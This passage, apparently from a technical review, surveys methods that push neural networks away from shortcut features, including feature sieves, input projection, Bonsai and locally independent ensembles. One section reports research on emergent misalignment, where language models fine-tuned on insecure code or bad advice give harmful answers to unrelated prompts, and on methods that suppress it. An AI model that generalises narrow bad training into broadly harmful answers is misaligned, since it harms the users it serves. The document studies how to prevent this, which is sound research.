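The figures above for the coloured digits and stacked images come from a search for settings on validation data in which the easy feature was random. When Tiwari and Shenoy repeated the search on stacked images with random photographs, the chosen settings left the digit intact. The resulting network scored 99.8% with the photographs randomised and 47.2% with the digits randomised. The method can therefore produce a network that relies on the digit or one that relies on the photograph, and the validation data determine which one the researcher keeps.

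The sieve's training loss needs no knowledge of the shortcut, but Tiwari and Shenoy used such knowledge when tuning the method on CelebA. They selected hyperparameters by validation accuracy averaged over the combinations of hair colour and gender, which requires gender labels. The NICO validation set likewise includes the contexts that are missing from the training set.

In-distribution validation gives no such help, so the 65.8% on BAR and the 40.0% on ImageNet-A, where the best competing method scored 36.0%, are better evidence that the erasing itself works. But the sieve started from a network already trained on ImageNet, and the starting point can greatly affect accuracy. On BAR, standard training reached 60.9% after self-supervised pretraining, which uses no labels. Some of the 30-point gain over the plain baseline may therefore come from the pretrained weights. Standard-training baselines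 on BAR also vary widely between papers.

### Altering the images instead of the layers

Niu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Roadblocks for Temporarily Disabling Shortcuts and Learning New Knowledge*, also train towards a uniform output, but they change the input and leave the first network as it is. They begin with a network $B$ that has finished training and presumably relies on a shortcut. An autoencoder, a network that takes in an image and produces a new version of it, then learns to turn each image $x$ into an altered image $\tilde{x}$ that $B$ cannot classify:

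$$\min_{\tilde{x}}\ \lambda_{\mathrm{rec}}\,\lVert \tilde{x}-x\rVert^2 + \lambda_{\mathrm{rb}}\,\left\lVert B(\tilde{x}) - \left[\tfrac{1}{n},\dots,\tfrac{1}{n}\right]\right\rVert^2.$$

In practice the minimisation runs over the autoencoder's parameters, and both terms are mean squared errors. The first keeps the altered image close to the original, and the second pushes $B$ towards an output that favours no class. A second classifier, the explorer, trains on the altered images with the true labels, in alternation with the autoencoder. If the explorer learns to classify these images, it can join $B$ as another network to be blocked, and the process can start again with a new explorer.

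Two networks can represent the same feature differently, which is one reason to alter the input instead. Niu and colleagues tried training networks to have dissimilar internal features and found that the networks rarely learned anything other than the shortcut. Altered images also show which features the autoencoder has disabled. It repainted coloured digits consistently and left their shapes readable. In photographs it mostly added noise or blur, around the outline of the face in CelebA and in the surroundings in BAR.

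The explorer reached 69.5% accuracy on BAR, against 49.9% for standard training in the same comparison. On CelebA, the task was to detect heavy make-up, with gender as the shortcut. Accuracy on images that contradict the shortcut rose from 33.8% to 64.1%, but these scores are not comparable with those for hair colour because the task is different. On ten-colour digits where 0.5% of the training images contradicted the colour rule, accuracy rose from 35.2% to 66.6%. A method that uses prior knowledge about the shortcut reached 70.5%.

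The two loss terms have to be balanced because an autoencoder held too close to the original image restores the shortcut, which the explorer then learns again, while one with too much freedom destroys the features the explorer needs. Across 25 combinations of weights for the two terms, scores on the test images ranged from 46.1% to 69.5%, and the BAR figure is the highest of these. This is oracle selection, in which the reported model is chosen using the test data, so someone without those images should expect a lower score.

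Niu and colleagues disable the shortcut only temporarily because an easy feature may be the right one. Their method preserves what the original network learned, whereas the sieve overwrites what the network's lower layers had learned. One can then combine the two networks, or treat disagreement between them as a warning that the input is unfamiliar. If it is clear which network uses the intended feature, one can discard the other. Removing features between separate training runs also preserves the first network.

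### Removing chosen concepts from language models

Since 2025, researchers have applied a more selective form of erasure to the fine-tuning of language models. They mostly address emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The training examples are consistent with both "write insecure code" and "be harmful in general", much as the stacked images can be classified by either the digit or the photograph.

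Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025. It starts from directions in the model's internal activity that represent an unwanted concept. If the columns of a matrix $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span these directions, the method replaces the activity $h$ during fine-tuning with

$$h' = h - UU^\top h.$$

CAFT applies the projection in both the forward and backward passes, so the model cannot lower its training loss by using the concept along those directions, and no gradient flows back through them to strengthen it. Unlike the feature sieve, which removes whatever its auxiliary classifier can use to predict the label, CAFT removes only what someone has selected.

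*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared CAFT with several alternatives in nine experiments, each with training data that combined a wanted and an unwanted trait. One experiment trained a model on French translations of harmful advice about extreme sports, with the aim of teaching it to answer in French without making it generally misaligned. On average, CAFT fell short of the best available trade-offs between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one. In three experiments where a prompt could not bring out the unwanted behaviour, CAFT did slightly better than inoculation prompting, which asks for that behaviour during training and drops the request afterwards.

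The methods that Riché and colleagues propose performed better, although the confidence intervals are too wide to say by how much. They do the opposite of ablation, in that a frozen add-on supplies the unwanted trait during training and the researchers remove the add-on afterwards. Because the add-on already accounts for part of the training data, training puts less pressure on the model to learn the trait itself. In effect, the methods use gradient starvation deliberately.

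Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalise unwanted features instead of projecting them out. They use a sparse autoencoder, which describes a layer's activity as a combination of many features that are mostly inactive. To choose among them, they compare the original model with a copy that has become misaligned after training on bad financial advice, and list the features that changed most. They then test which of these cause misalignment when added to the original model and reduce it when subtracted from the copy, with another language model judging the answers. This leaves 20 features. Fine-tuning starts again from the original model, with a penalty on any movement of these features in the harmful direction:

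$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{block}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k\in K^+}\max(0,\, z_k - z_k^{\mathrm{base}})^2 + \sum_{k\in K^-}\max(0,\, z_k^{\mathrm{base}} - z_k)^2\right].$$

Here $z_k$ is the activity of feature $k$ in the model during fine-tuning, and $z_k^{\mathrm{base}}$ is its activity in the original model. The set $K^+$ contains the features whose activity rises with misalignment, and $K^-$ contains those whose activity falls with it.

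Without the penalty, training on bad financial advice led to misaligned answers on 40% of unrelated test prompts. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21%, and a very strong one to 2.8%, though 12% of the answers were then incoherent. Penalising the same 20 features also reduced misalignment from training on other kinds of bad examples. At an intermediate strength, misalignment fell by 93% on average across six domains, incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the model's success at its narrow task fell by a relative 4% or so. That task was to give bad advice, so the model still learned the narrow behaviour but mostly did not extend it to unrelated prompts.

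Methods like these need a person or a model to choose the concepts. Ustaomeroglu and Qu could choose theirs because they already had a misaligned copy and a judge that recognised misalignment. In *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026), a language model proposes the concepts that an image classifier should rely on. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that people often cannot name the unwanted concept in advance, as the surprise discovery of emergent misalignment shows. Its method, GRASP, projects out spurious patterns without needing labels for them. In a 32-billion-parameter coding model, GRASP removed all the misalignment caused by training on insecure code and kept 98% of the task performance of ordinary fine-tuning.

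Choosing the right features to penalise may not be enough in long training runs. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more than one pass through the data, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. Freezing all the layers after the penalised one did not prevent this. The misalignment disappeared when they replaced the trained model's activations at the penalised layer with the original model's as each word was generated. The signal was therefore passing through that layer in a form that the penalty did not cover. A new search found more features there that could steer the model towards misalignment, and penalising these along with the original set kept misalignment consistently lower.

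## Removing what one network learned and training again

Another way to learn a second feature is to fully train a network, identify what it relied on, block that, and train a new network on the same labels. This approach leaves the first network intact and can be repeated many times, whereas the feature sieve erases features during a single training run.

### Projecting the inputs

The simplest version is OrthoP, which Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, designed for networks with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit in such a network responds to the input along a single direction, given by its row of the first-layer weight matrix. If training pulls all the rows towards a few shared directions, the network ignores the rest of the input. OrthoP finds the leading directions by principal component analysis of the weights. With these directions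 as the columns of a matrix $V$ (perpendicular unit vectors), the second network trains on

$$P_\perp x = (I - VV^\top)\,x$$

and the original labels.

Morwani and colleagues prove that the two networks use different features under certain conditions. The task has two classes, and the input coordinates are statistically independent given the class. A single threshold can separate the classes on only one coordinate, $x_1$. At least one other coordinate also separates them perfectly, but only with a nonlinear boundary. The hidden layer is infinitely wide, and its initial weights are scaled so that they can change substantially during training. If training converges and some technical conditions hold, every first-layer weight vector ends up pointing along $x_1$, however many other coordinates there are. The projection then sets $x_1$ to zero on every example, so the second network's output can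 depend only on $x_2,\dots,x_d$.

The scale of the starting weights also matters in practice. When Morwani and colleagues used a scale at which the weights barely move during training, the rows of the weight matrix never collapsed onto a few directions. The network's output still depended on only a few directions, but they had to run a separate optimisation to find them.

The networks in these experiments were trained on the 2,048 features that a frozen ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, computes from an image. On Waterbirds, three directions in this feature space almost entirely determined the first network's predictions. Its accuracy fell only from 91.9% to 91.5% when everything outside those directions came from another image. In a separate Waterbirds comparison, the first network scored 90.3%, and a second network, trained after OrthoP removed such directions, scored 89.9%. The drop was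 larger on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, where the first network scored 79.7% and the second 71.9%.

The second network made somewhat different mistakes. On Waterbirds, about 85% of the errors made by the network with fewer errors were also made by the other, compared with 97% for two networks trained independently. When Morwani and colleagues averaged each pair's logits and added Gaussian noise to the ResNet features, the OrthoP pair was much more robust than the independent pair. But this noise perturbs every feature, whereas a shortcut fails by indicating the wrong class. Their Waterbirds score also weights each group by its share of the training set, so waterbirds on land, about 1% of the images, have little effect on it. The second network may have used the bird or what was left of the background.

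### Projecting the weights of every layer

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis by Yunis (2026), extends the idea to deeper networks and many more rounds. Yunis observes that a few large singular values come to dominate a network's weight matrices during training, and treats the corresponding directions as the features the network has learned.

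At the end of each round, the method decomposes every weight matrix as $W=\sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$ and adds the top $k$ input directions $v_i$ to a growing store $\tilde V$ for that layer. It then reinitialises the weights and trains again, replacing each gradient by

$$\nabla W' = \nabla W\,(I-\tilde V\tilde V^\top).$$

The weights undergo the same projection, partly because an optimiser with momentum could otherwise move them back into the forbidden directions. Projecting the weights gives the same result, $W(I-\tilde V\tilde V^\top)x$, as projecting the input, so the first layer in effect gets repeated rounds of OrthoP. The real differences from OrthoP seem to be the treatment of later layers and the number of rounds, although Yunis calls OrthoP a naive projection that is easy to fool in high dimensions.

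Yunis tested this on MNIST-CIFAR, whose images stack a digit and a photograph that each identify the class. Yunis trained a four-layer fully connected network for up to 50 rounds and removed three more directions per layer each time. To see which part a network used, Yunis swapped either the digit or the photograph for one from the other class and kept the label, so that a network relying only on the swapped part would get every image wrong. In the early rounds, swapping the digits produced an error close to 100%, and swapping the photographs made no difference. In later rounds, swapping the photographs produced errors above 70%, while swapping the digits produced errors only slightly higher than the network's ordinary validation error.

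So the method made networks use the photograph, with no information about which half was the shortcut. However, validation error rose over the rounds while training error stayed near zero. It may have risen because the photograph gained influence only after the projections had destroyed most of the digit. The first-layer directions began as detectors for whole digits, then became detectors for finer and finer strokes. It is less clear that the internal features improved. A linear classifier using the middle layers of five networks distinguished cars from trucks with 65.1% accuracy for early rounds and 69.3% for late ones, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points for the late figure.

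### New directions with the same content

The method stopped helping when Yunis moved to ResNet-18, a convolutional network. The networks trained on ten of ImageNet's thousand classes, and a linear classifier then used their combined features to recognise the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Ten networks from successive rounds of projection reached 30.4%, and ten that differed only in their random seed reached 29.8%. (A single network four times as wide, with more parameters than the ten together, managed 25.1%.)

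Yunis's explanation is that perpendicular directions need not carry different information. A network can shuffle the order of its internal units, which changes the weight vectors, and undo the shuffle in the next layer. A similarity measure that ignores such shuffles, centred kernel alignment (CKA), found the projected networks about as alike as the ones with different seeds. For a batch of examples, let the rows of $X$ and $Y$ be two networks' centred internal features. Then

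$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^\top,\,YY^\top\rangle}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert_F\,\lVert YY^\top\rVert_F},$$

which compares how the two networks judge the examples' similarity to one another. Yunis next trained each new network with a penalty on its CKA with a randomly chosen earlier one. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 35.7%, a clear gain, though on a test of how well features transfer to a new task and not of whether a network avoids a shortcut.

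The gain disappeared in language models. Yunis trained six small transformers on simple stories and tested their averaged predictions on Simple English Wikipedia. The cross-entropy (lower is better) was 7.69 with the CKA penalty and 7.68 with different seeds. The penalty made the models' internal features less alike, but the gradients of the prediction loss stayed as similar as before, which suggests that the penalty changed how the models encoded information but not what they computed.

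That led Yunis to compare outputs instead, using negative correlation learning, which Liu and Yao introduced in 1999. It trains an ensemble of $m$ models to be accurate together and different individually:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}(f_{\text{ens}})-\frac{\gamma}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d(f_{\text{ens}},f_i),$$

where $f_{\text{ens}}$ is the combined prediction, $d$ measures the difference between two predictions and $\gamma$ sets how much difference is worth. Yunis trained the models one after another, since joint training can collapse to poor solutions, and compared each with a single earlier model at a time. Two measures of difference over the whole vocabulary gave 7.69. Counting only the probability of the correct word gave 7.66, with a standard deviation of 0.02, which Yunis regards as no real improvement. Giving more weight to words that an earlier model had predicted wrongly or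 with little confidence did no better (7.65 to 7.66).

One likely reason is that the formula rewards disagreement even when the earlier model was right. The test may also have been too hard to reveal much. If the cross-entropy is in nats, as is usual, 7.68 is equivalent to choosing among about 2,200 equally likely words. The result is evidence against a low-compute, sequential version of negative correlation learning on small language models, but it is little evidence about the original method on other tasks.

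### Making old features useless for the objective

Bonsai, or Rich Feature Construction, changes the training objective instead of editing the weights, so that repeating the first network's answers no longer gives a low loss. *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou, 2022) divides the method into a discovery phase and a synthesis phase.

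The first discovery round trains a network in the standard way and stops when it starts to overfit. The method then splits the training set into the examples this network classifies correctly and those it gets wrong. Next, it trains a new network with the group DRO objective, which minimises the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss. The groups come from an earlier network's mistakes, so they need no human labels. Each further round adds two more groups.

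Colored MNIST shows why this works. If the first network uses only colour, then colour matches the label on every example in one group and on none in the other, where a second network that used colour would always be wrong. Shape predicts the label correctly about 75% of the time in both groups, because the dataset's random label flips do not depend on whether the colour matches. The new objective therefore favours shape, although colour is more accurate overall.

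Synthesis combines the networks by distillation, which trains one network to reproduce the outputs of others. A single feature extractor $\Phi$ feeds $K$ linear output layers, and layer $k$ learns to predict the labels that the $k$-th discovery network assigned. The loss gives the group of examples that every network classified correctly the same weight as the group of remaining examples. The output layers have to be simple because, if they could do the whole task themselves, the distillation would succeed even if $\Phi$ passed the image through unchanged.

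Zhang and colleagues then trained a classifier on the frozen features. On Colored MNIST, they used two discovery rounds, compared several training methods, and chose the settings by test accuracy.

| Colored MNIST test accuracy (Zhang and colleagues) | After standard pretraining | On frozen Bonsai features |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 27.3% | 35.6% |
| Spectral decoupling | 65.5% | 70.4% |
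| IGA (aligns gradients across environments) | 50.7% | 70.0% |
| vREx (evens out losses across environments) | 69.3% | 69.9% |

A network trained without colour reached 72.1%. Bonsai brought weaker methods up to the level of the best one, but vREx gained almost nothing. Standard training still relied mainly on colour even when the representation included both features, so a method for selecting the right feature was still needed.

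Keeping both features helped on a reversed version of the dataset, where shape is more predictive than colour. A method that assumes the second-easiest feature is the right one scored 70.9% on the original dataset but 51.0% on the reversed version. With the Bonsai features, standard training scored 71.7% on the reversed version and vREx scored 84.0%.

The results on Camelyon17 are more relevant to practice. The task is to detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital that contributed no training data. With settings chosen on images from the training hospitals, standard training scored 66.6%, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points across five runs. A classifier on frozen features from two discovery rounds scored 78.2%, with a standard deviation of 2.6. This was better than either discovery network alone, the second of which scored 73.2%.

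The network from a third round scored only 61.8% by itself, and adding it to the synthesis lowered the final result to 72.9%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its features were weaker and that more features are harder to distill into a representation of fixed size.

Bonsai also needs the first network to make some mistakes, because otherwise one of the two groups is empty. Zhang and colleagues consider the task solved when there are no mistakes. On MNIST-CIFAR, training would then stop with a network that uses only the digit.

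### How much ordinary reruns achieve

Some of Bonsai's benefit might come simply from training more than one network. Zhang and Bottou, two of Bonsai's developers, examined this in a follow-up paper, *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions* (2022). They trained networks that differed only in their random seeds and concatenated their final features.

Ten ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet and joined in this way matched a single much larger network on ImageNet (78.4% against 78.5%). When a linear classifier used the features to identify species in iNaturalist, the ten networks scored 49.7% and the large one 38.7%. Four networks trained separately scored 46.6% on iNaturalist, while four joined from the start and trained as one scored 41.9%, and one part of the jointly trained version accounted for nearly all of its performance.

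Zhang and Bottou argue that a single training run discards features that add nothing to training performance, even if they would be useful elsewhere. For instance, weight decay improved a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.4% to 94.9%, but its features gave only 29.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 49.7% without weight decay. In another experiment, joining five snapshots from one run worked about as well as joining five separate networks when each new class had only a few examples. The network had evidently learned features during the run and later dropped them.

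They also repeated the Camelyon17 test, again with settings chosen on the training hospitals and a final classifier trained in the standard way.

| Camelyon17 (Zhang and Bottou) | Networks combined | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Different seeds, joined | 2 | 74.3 ± 8.0% |
| Different seeds, joined | 20 | 76.5 ± 0.5% |
| Different seeds, distilled into one | 2 | 66.9 ± 4.8% |
| Different seeds, distilled into one | 20 | 73.2 ± 2.3% |
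| Bonsai, distilled into one | 2 | 78.2 ± 2.6% |

When two networks were distilled into one, training them with different seeds gave no improvement over standard training, while Bonsai gave an improvement of more than 11 points, so its altered objective clearly helped. But combining twenty networks came within two points of Bonsai with no attempt to make the networks differ. Retraining with new seeds cannot be expected to help when one shortcut dominates, since the networks that Shah and colleagues trained independently all relied on the same simple feature.

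### What a removed direction takes with it

Projection assumes that the shortcut and the core feature lie along different directions, and that the first network used only the shortcut. A two-dimensional example, which does not come from these papers, shows what happens otherwise. Let an input be $(s,c)$, where $s$ is the value of the shortcut and $c$ that of the core feature. A network that relies on $s$ alone uses the direction $(1,0)$, and projecting this out leaves $c$ untouched. A network that weights both equally uses $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, and the projection leaves

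$$\frac{s-c}{2}\,(1,-1).$$

If both features equal the label throughout training, this is zero for every example, and the second network cannot learn either feature. So projection works best when the first network relies entirely on the shortcut. If the first network also uses some of the core feature, projection may remove that too.

The opposite problem arises when a shortcut occupies many directions, as the digit did in Yunis's experiment. Removing a few of them leaves the next network with a slightly harder version of the same shortcut. Bonsai doesn't use directions, but its groups depend on every kind of mistake, so a later round may have to fit mislabelled or unusually difficult images as well as those on which the shortcut failed.

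None of these methods has a reliable rule for when to stop. Users of OrthoP must choose how many directions to remove, and Zhang and colleagues fixed the number of Bonsai rounds in advance. On Camelyon17, only images from the test hospital showed that the third round did harm. Accuracy on held-out training data can even favor the wrong network. In Yunis's experiment, validation error was low in the first rounds, when the network relied entirely on the digit, and rose as the photograph gained influence. Stopping at the best validation score would have kept a network that relied on the digit, which is the kind the method was meant to replace.

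## Locally independent predictors: ensembles with orthogonal input gradients

Projection methods compare networks by their weights, and Bonsai compares them by their mistakes. Another approach is to compare how their outputs respond to the input. The input gradient, the derivative of a model's output with respect to its input, shows which parts of an example the output is locally sensitive to. Models that rely on different features should have different input gradients, so penalising similar gradients might push them towards different features.

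### Penalising the inputs that an earlier model used

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, began with a penalty for correcting a single model. A person marks the inputs that should not matter, setting $A_{nd}=1$ if input $d$ is irrelevant for example $n$ and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

$$-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} + \lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log\hat y_{nk}\right)^2 + \lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2,$$

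where $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability that the model gives to class $k$. The first term is the usual classification loss, the second penalises sensitivity to the marked inputs, and the third is weight decay.

Often nobody knows which inputs to mark, so the paper proposes a procedure, find-another-explanation, that fills in $A$ automatically. It trains a model without marks, computes the model's input gradient on every training example, and marks each input whose gradient is at least a set fraction (often 0.67) of the largest one for that example. It then trains a second model with these marks, a third with the marks from both earlier models, and so on until accuracy falls or the gradients stop changing.

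Ross and colleagues tried this on 5×5-pixel images in which either of two rules was enough to determine the class. In one class, the four corners were the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row were all different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Models trained in the standard way learned the corner rule from every random start. The second model used the top row, and the third, which could use neither rule, had noisy gradients and low accuracy.

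They also added a grey square to a randomly chosen corner of each handwritten digit image. The square's shade revealed the digit in training but was random in the test set. A standard network scored 55% on the test set, while the same design scored 96% on ordinary digits. The second model matched the accuracy on ordinary digits, although nobody had marked the squares. By the last round, however, the models had in some cases started to use the squares again.

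Find-another-explanation works only if the first model leaves a useful input unused. *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification* (Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez, 2018) shows how it fails with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that always have the same sign in training. The sign of either input gives the label, but a standard network learned a blend of the two. The procedure then marks both inputs as used, which leaves the second model with nothing to use. The paper therefore proposes training the models together and penalising similar input gradients, so that two models can share inputs as long as they combine them differently.

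### Deriving the penalty from local independence

Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, developed this idea into local independence training. Let $f$ and $g$ be two models that each output a logit. They are locally independent at $x$ if $f$ does not change when the input moves a small distance in the direction in which $g$ rises fastest. If $x_{g\max}$ is the point with the highest value of $g$ within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$, the condition is

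$$f(x_{g\max}) = f(x)\quad\text{for every sufficiently small }\epsilon.$$

The average squared violation measures how far the models are from this condition:

$$\mathrm{IndepErr}(f,g)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(x_{g\max})-f(x)\right)^2\right].$$

Computing this exactly would require a search for $x_{g\max}$ around every example at every training step. For small $\epsilon$ the gradient makes the search unnecessary, because $g$ rises fastest along its own gradient:

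$$x_{g\max}\approx x+\epsilon\,\frac{\nabla g(x)}{\lVert\nabla g(x)\rVert}.$$

A first-order Taylor expansion of $f$ around $x$ then gives

$$f(x_{g\max})-f(x)\approx\epsilon\,\frac{\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla g(x)}{\lVert\nabla g(x)\rVert}=\epsilon\,\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert\cos\left(\nabla f(x),\nabla g(x)\right).$$

To first order, $f$ stays constant if the two gradients are orthogonal. The length $\lVert\nabla f\rVert$ measures only how steep $f$ is, and a model could reduce the error simply by becoming flatter. Ross and colleagues found it helpful to normalise the gradients and use only the cosine. They square it, so opposite gradients count as just as dependent as parallel ones. The full loss for an ensemble with parameters $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M$ is

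$$\mathcal L=\sum_m\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(y\mid f(x;\theta_m))\right]+\lambda\sum_{\ell\ne m}\mathbb{E}\left[\cos^2\left(\nabla_x f(x;\theta_m),\nabla_x f(x;\theta_\ell)\right)\right].$$

The same penalty has a statistical interpretation. Suppose that one adds Gaussian noise $\delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$ to an input. If the noise is very small, the outputs change by $\nabla f\cdot\delta$ and $\nabla g\cdot\delta$. The covariance of these changes is $\sigma^2\,\nabla f\cdot\nabla g$, and their variances are $\sigma^2\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2$ and $\sigma^2\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2$, so their correlation is the cosine between the gradients. The changes are also Gaussian, which means that their mutual information (how much one reveals about the other) is

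$$I=-\tfrac12\ln\left(1-\cos^2(\nabla f,\nabla g)\right).$$

The mutual information between two models' responses to a tiny random disturbance of the input is zero when their input gradients are orthogonal, and it grows without limit as the gradients line up. When it is zero, one model's response gives no information about the other's. The models can still make the same prediction on every training example.

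### An example with two inputs

Take the case in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same sign in training, and suppose that the training points fill the two quadrants where this is true. The predictors $x_1$, $x_2$ and $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$ all classify every point correctly. Their gradients are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The squared cosine is 0 between the first two, whereas between $x_1$ and the blend it is

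$$\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\right)^2=0.5,$$

which corresponds to a mutual information of half a bit.

The only linear direction orthogonal to the blend $x_1+x_2$ is $x_1-x_2$, whose sign varies within each class, so it cannot predict the label. Apart from rescaling, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the only pair of linear predictors that is both accurate and orthogonal. The loss therefore favours learning the two features separately, whereas standard training blends them.

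The separated predictors disagree wherever the inputs have different signs. If $x_1$ is a shortcut that stops working, the predictor $x_2$ is unaffected. But averaging the two logits gives $(x_1+x_2)/2$, which makes the same decisions as the blend, so in this case the separation helps only if someone chooses one member of the ensemble.

The number of inputs $D$ also limits how many models can be locally independent. Suppose that $M$ models have nonzero, mutually orthogonal gradients $g_1,\dots,g_M$ at some point, and that $\sum_i c_i g_i=0$. Taking the dot product with $g_j$ gives $c_j\lVert g_j\rVert^2=0$, so every coefficient is zero and the gradients are linearly independent. At most $D$ vectors in a $D$-dimensional space can be linearly independent, so $M \le D$.

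In practice the limit is usually lower because every model must also fit the labels. If the data fully determine the decision boundary, they support only one model. In the 2018 experiments, training too many models usually left some with low training accuracy rather than similar gradients, so low accuracy is a practical sign to stop adding models. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) states that the number of models satisfying the constraint grows exponentially with the input dimension. That can be true if gradients only need to be orthogonal within a fixed tolerance, but the limit for exact orthogonality is $D$.

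### Training on inner points and testing on outer ones

Ross and colleagues tested local independence training on five standard classification datasets, using ensembles of 2 to 13 small networks. They compared it with random restarts, which train the same networks from different starting weights without a penalty. In one experiment they split each dataset at random, and in the other they trained on the half of the examples nearest the centre of the data and used the outer half for validation and testing.

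| AUC (Ross and colleagues) | Random split, restarts | Random split, local independence | Outer points, restarts | Outer points, local independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Ionosphere | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Sonar | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| SPECTF | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Electricity | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

On random splits the gains were small or absent. On the outer points the method clearly helped on two of the five datasets. Local independence also beat ensemble methods that try to create diversity in other ways, the best of which reached 0.90 on ionosphere and 0.94 on mushroom. On the outer ionosphere points, the average correlation between the members' errors was 0.2, compared with about 1 for random restarts.

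The validation examples used to choose the penalty strength and the ensemble size also came from the outer half. Every method had this advantage, but someone with only inner points would have to choose the settings without such examples. The experiment also doesn't test a known shortcut, since nobody made a feature stop predicting the label. It shows that the ensembles sometimes extrapolate better, which is weaker evidence than a test in which a particular feature fails.

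### Intensive-care patients

Models in a larger experiment used laboratory results, vital signs and basic demographics to predict whether intensive care patients would die in hospital. With the full dataset of 1,053,490 patient visits, local independence and random restarts both had an AUC of 0.750. Validation most often selected the weakest penalty available. With only 1,000 training cases, local independence had an AUC of 0.711, compared with 0.684 for random restarts and 0.697 for the best of the other methods.

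Ross and colleagues suggest that more rules fit a small dataset, and that normally trained networks all settle on similar ones. They found that the average gradients of five locally independent networks trained on 1,000 cases resembled those of a normal network trained on the full data. Two strongly independent networks gave about the same improvement as 13 weakly independent ones. These results suggest that the method can partly make up for scarce data.

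The researchers also discussed the networks' gradients with two intensive-care clinicians. In normally trained networks, the predicted risk of death rose with age and blood urea nitrogen and fell with weight and urine output, as expected. The predicted risk also fell somewhat as creatinine rose. This confused the clinicians, because high creatinine, like high urea nitrogen and low urine output, is a sign of kidney failure.

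The three measurements carry overlapping information, so a network can give one of them too much weight and compensate with the wrong sign on another. In a pair of locally independent networks, one associated high creatinine with a higher risk of death, and the two roughly split the other main features. The clinicians found that these networks made more sense individually, and that their differences helped reveal the overlap. This is a useful way to inspect a dataset, but two clinicians' opinions do not establish that either network relied on the right causes.

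### Agreeing on the training data and differing elsewhere

Many ensemble methods, including negative correlation learning, reward different predictions on the training examples. But when two classifiers disagree about a two-class training example, one of them must get its known label wrong. *Input-gradient space particle inference for neural network ensembles* (Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues, 2023) says this is probably why comparing networks on training inputs leads to underfitting.

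Local independence instead aims for members that can agree on every training example but differ in what they would predict if the inputs changed. Ross and colleagues illustrated this with two-dimensional datasets that had large gaps between groups of points. Local independence training produced different decision boundaries across the gaps over a wide range of penalty strengths, mostly with little loss of accuracy. Negative correlation learning left the boundaries identical when its reward was weak and reduced one model to guessing when it was strong. In a narrow range between these, it changed the boundaries only within the region covered by the training points.

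The conflict between disagreement and accuracy also appears in language models. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) rewarded a copy of a model for predicting its training text differently from the original. At one strength of the reward, the spread between their predictions was 2.74 times that of a control pair, but the loss of their averaged predictions rose by about 0.0013 bits per byte. More spread helps an ensemble only if the benefit outweighs the individual members' loss of accuracy.

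### Activation functions, cost and units

Ross and colleagues found that local independence training worked well with ReLU and similar activation functions but gave inconsistent results with sigmoid and tanh. They suggest this may be because the outputs of sigmoid and tanh level off far from the data, while ReLU extrapolates in a straight line.

The penalty contains a derivative, so minimising it requires second derivatives. This uses more memory, and training took about 1.5 times as long as with random restarts. A later method by Trinh and colleagues, which also pushes input gradients apart, took roughly three times as long to train as an ordinary ensemble.

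The squared cosine also depends on the units of the inputs. The predictors $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ have orthogonal gradients. With $x_1$ in units ten times as large, the same predictors have gradients $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$, and their squared cosine rises from 0 to 0.96. Standardising every input first removes this dependence.

Standardising does not help when the recorded inputs mix the underlying features. *Controlling Directions Orthogonal to a Classifier* (2022) proves this with a counterexample. In a simplified version, features $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent within each class, but the recorded inputs are $x_1=z_1-z_2$ and $x_2=z_2$. A classifier that uses only $z_1$ has to compute $x_1+x_2$, so its gradient is $(1,1)$. One that uses only $z_2$ has the gradient $(0,1)$. The squared cosine between these gradients is 0.5, although the classifiers share no feature. The predictor that is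 exactly orthogonal to the first is $x_2-x_1=2z_2-z_1$, which uses both features. The paper also shows that a classifier that reuses part of the first feature can have a lower total loss than one that uses only the second.

### Data on a thin surface

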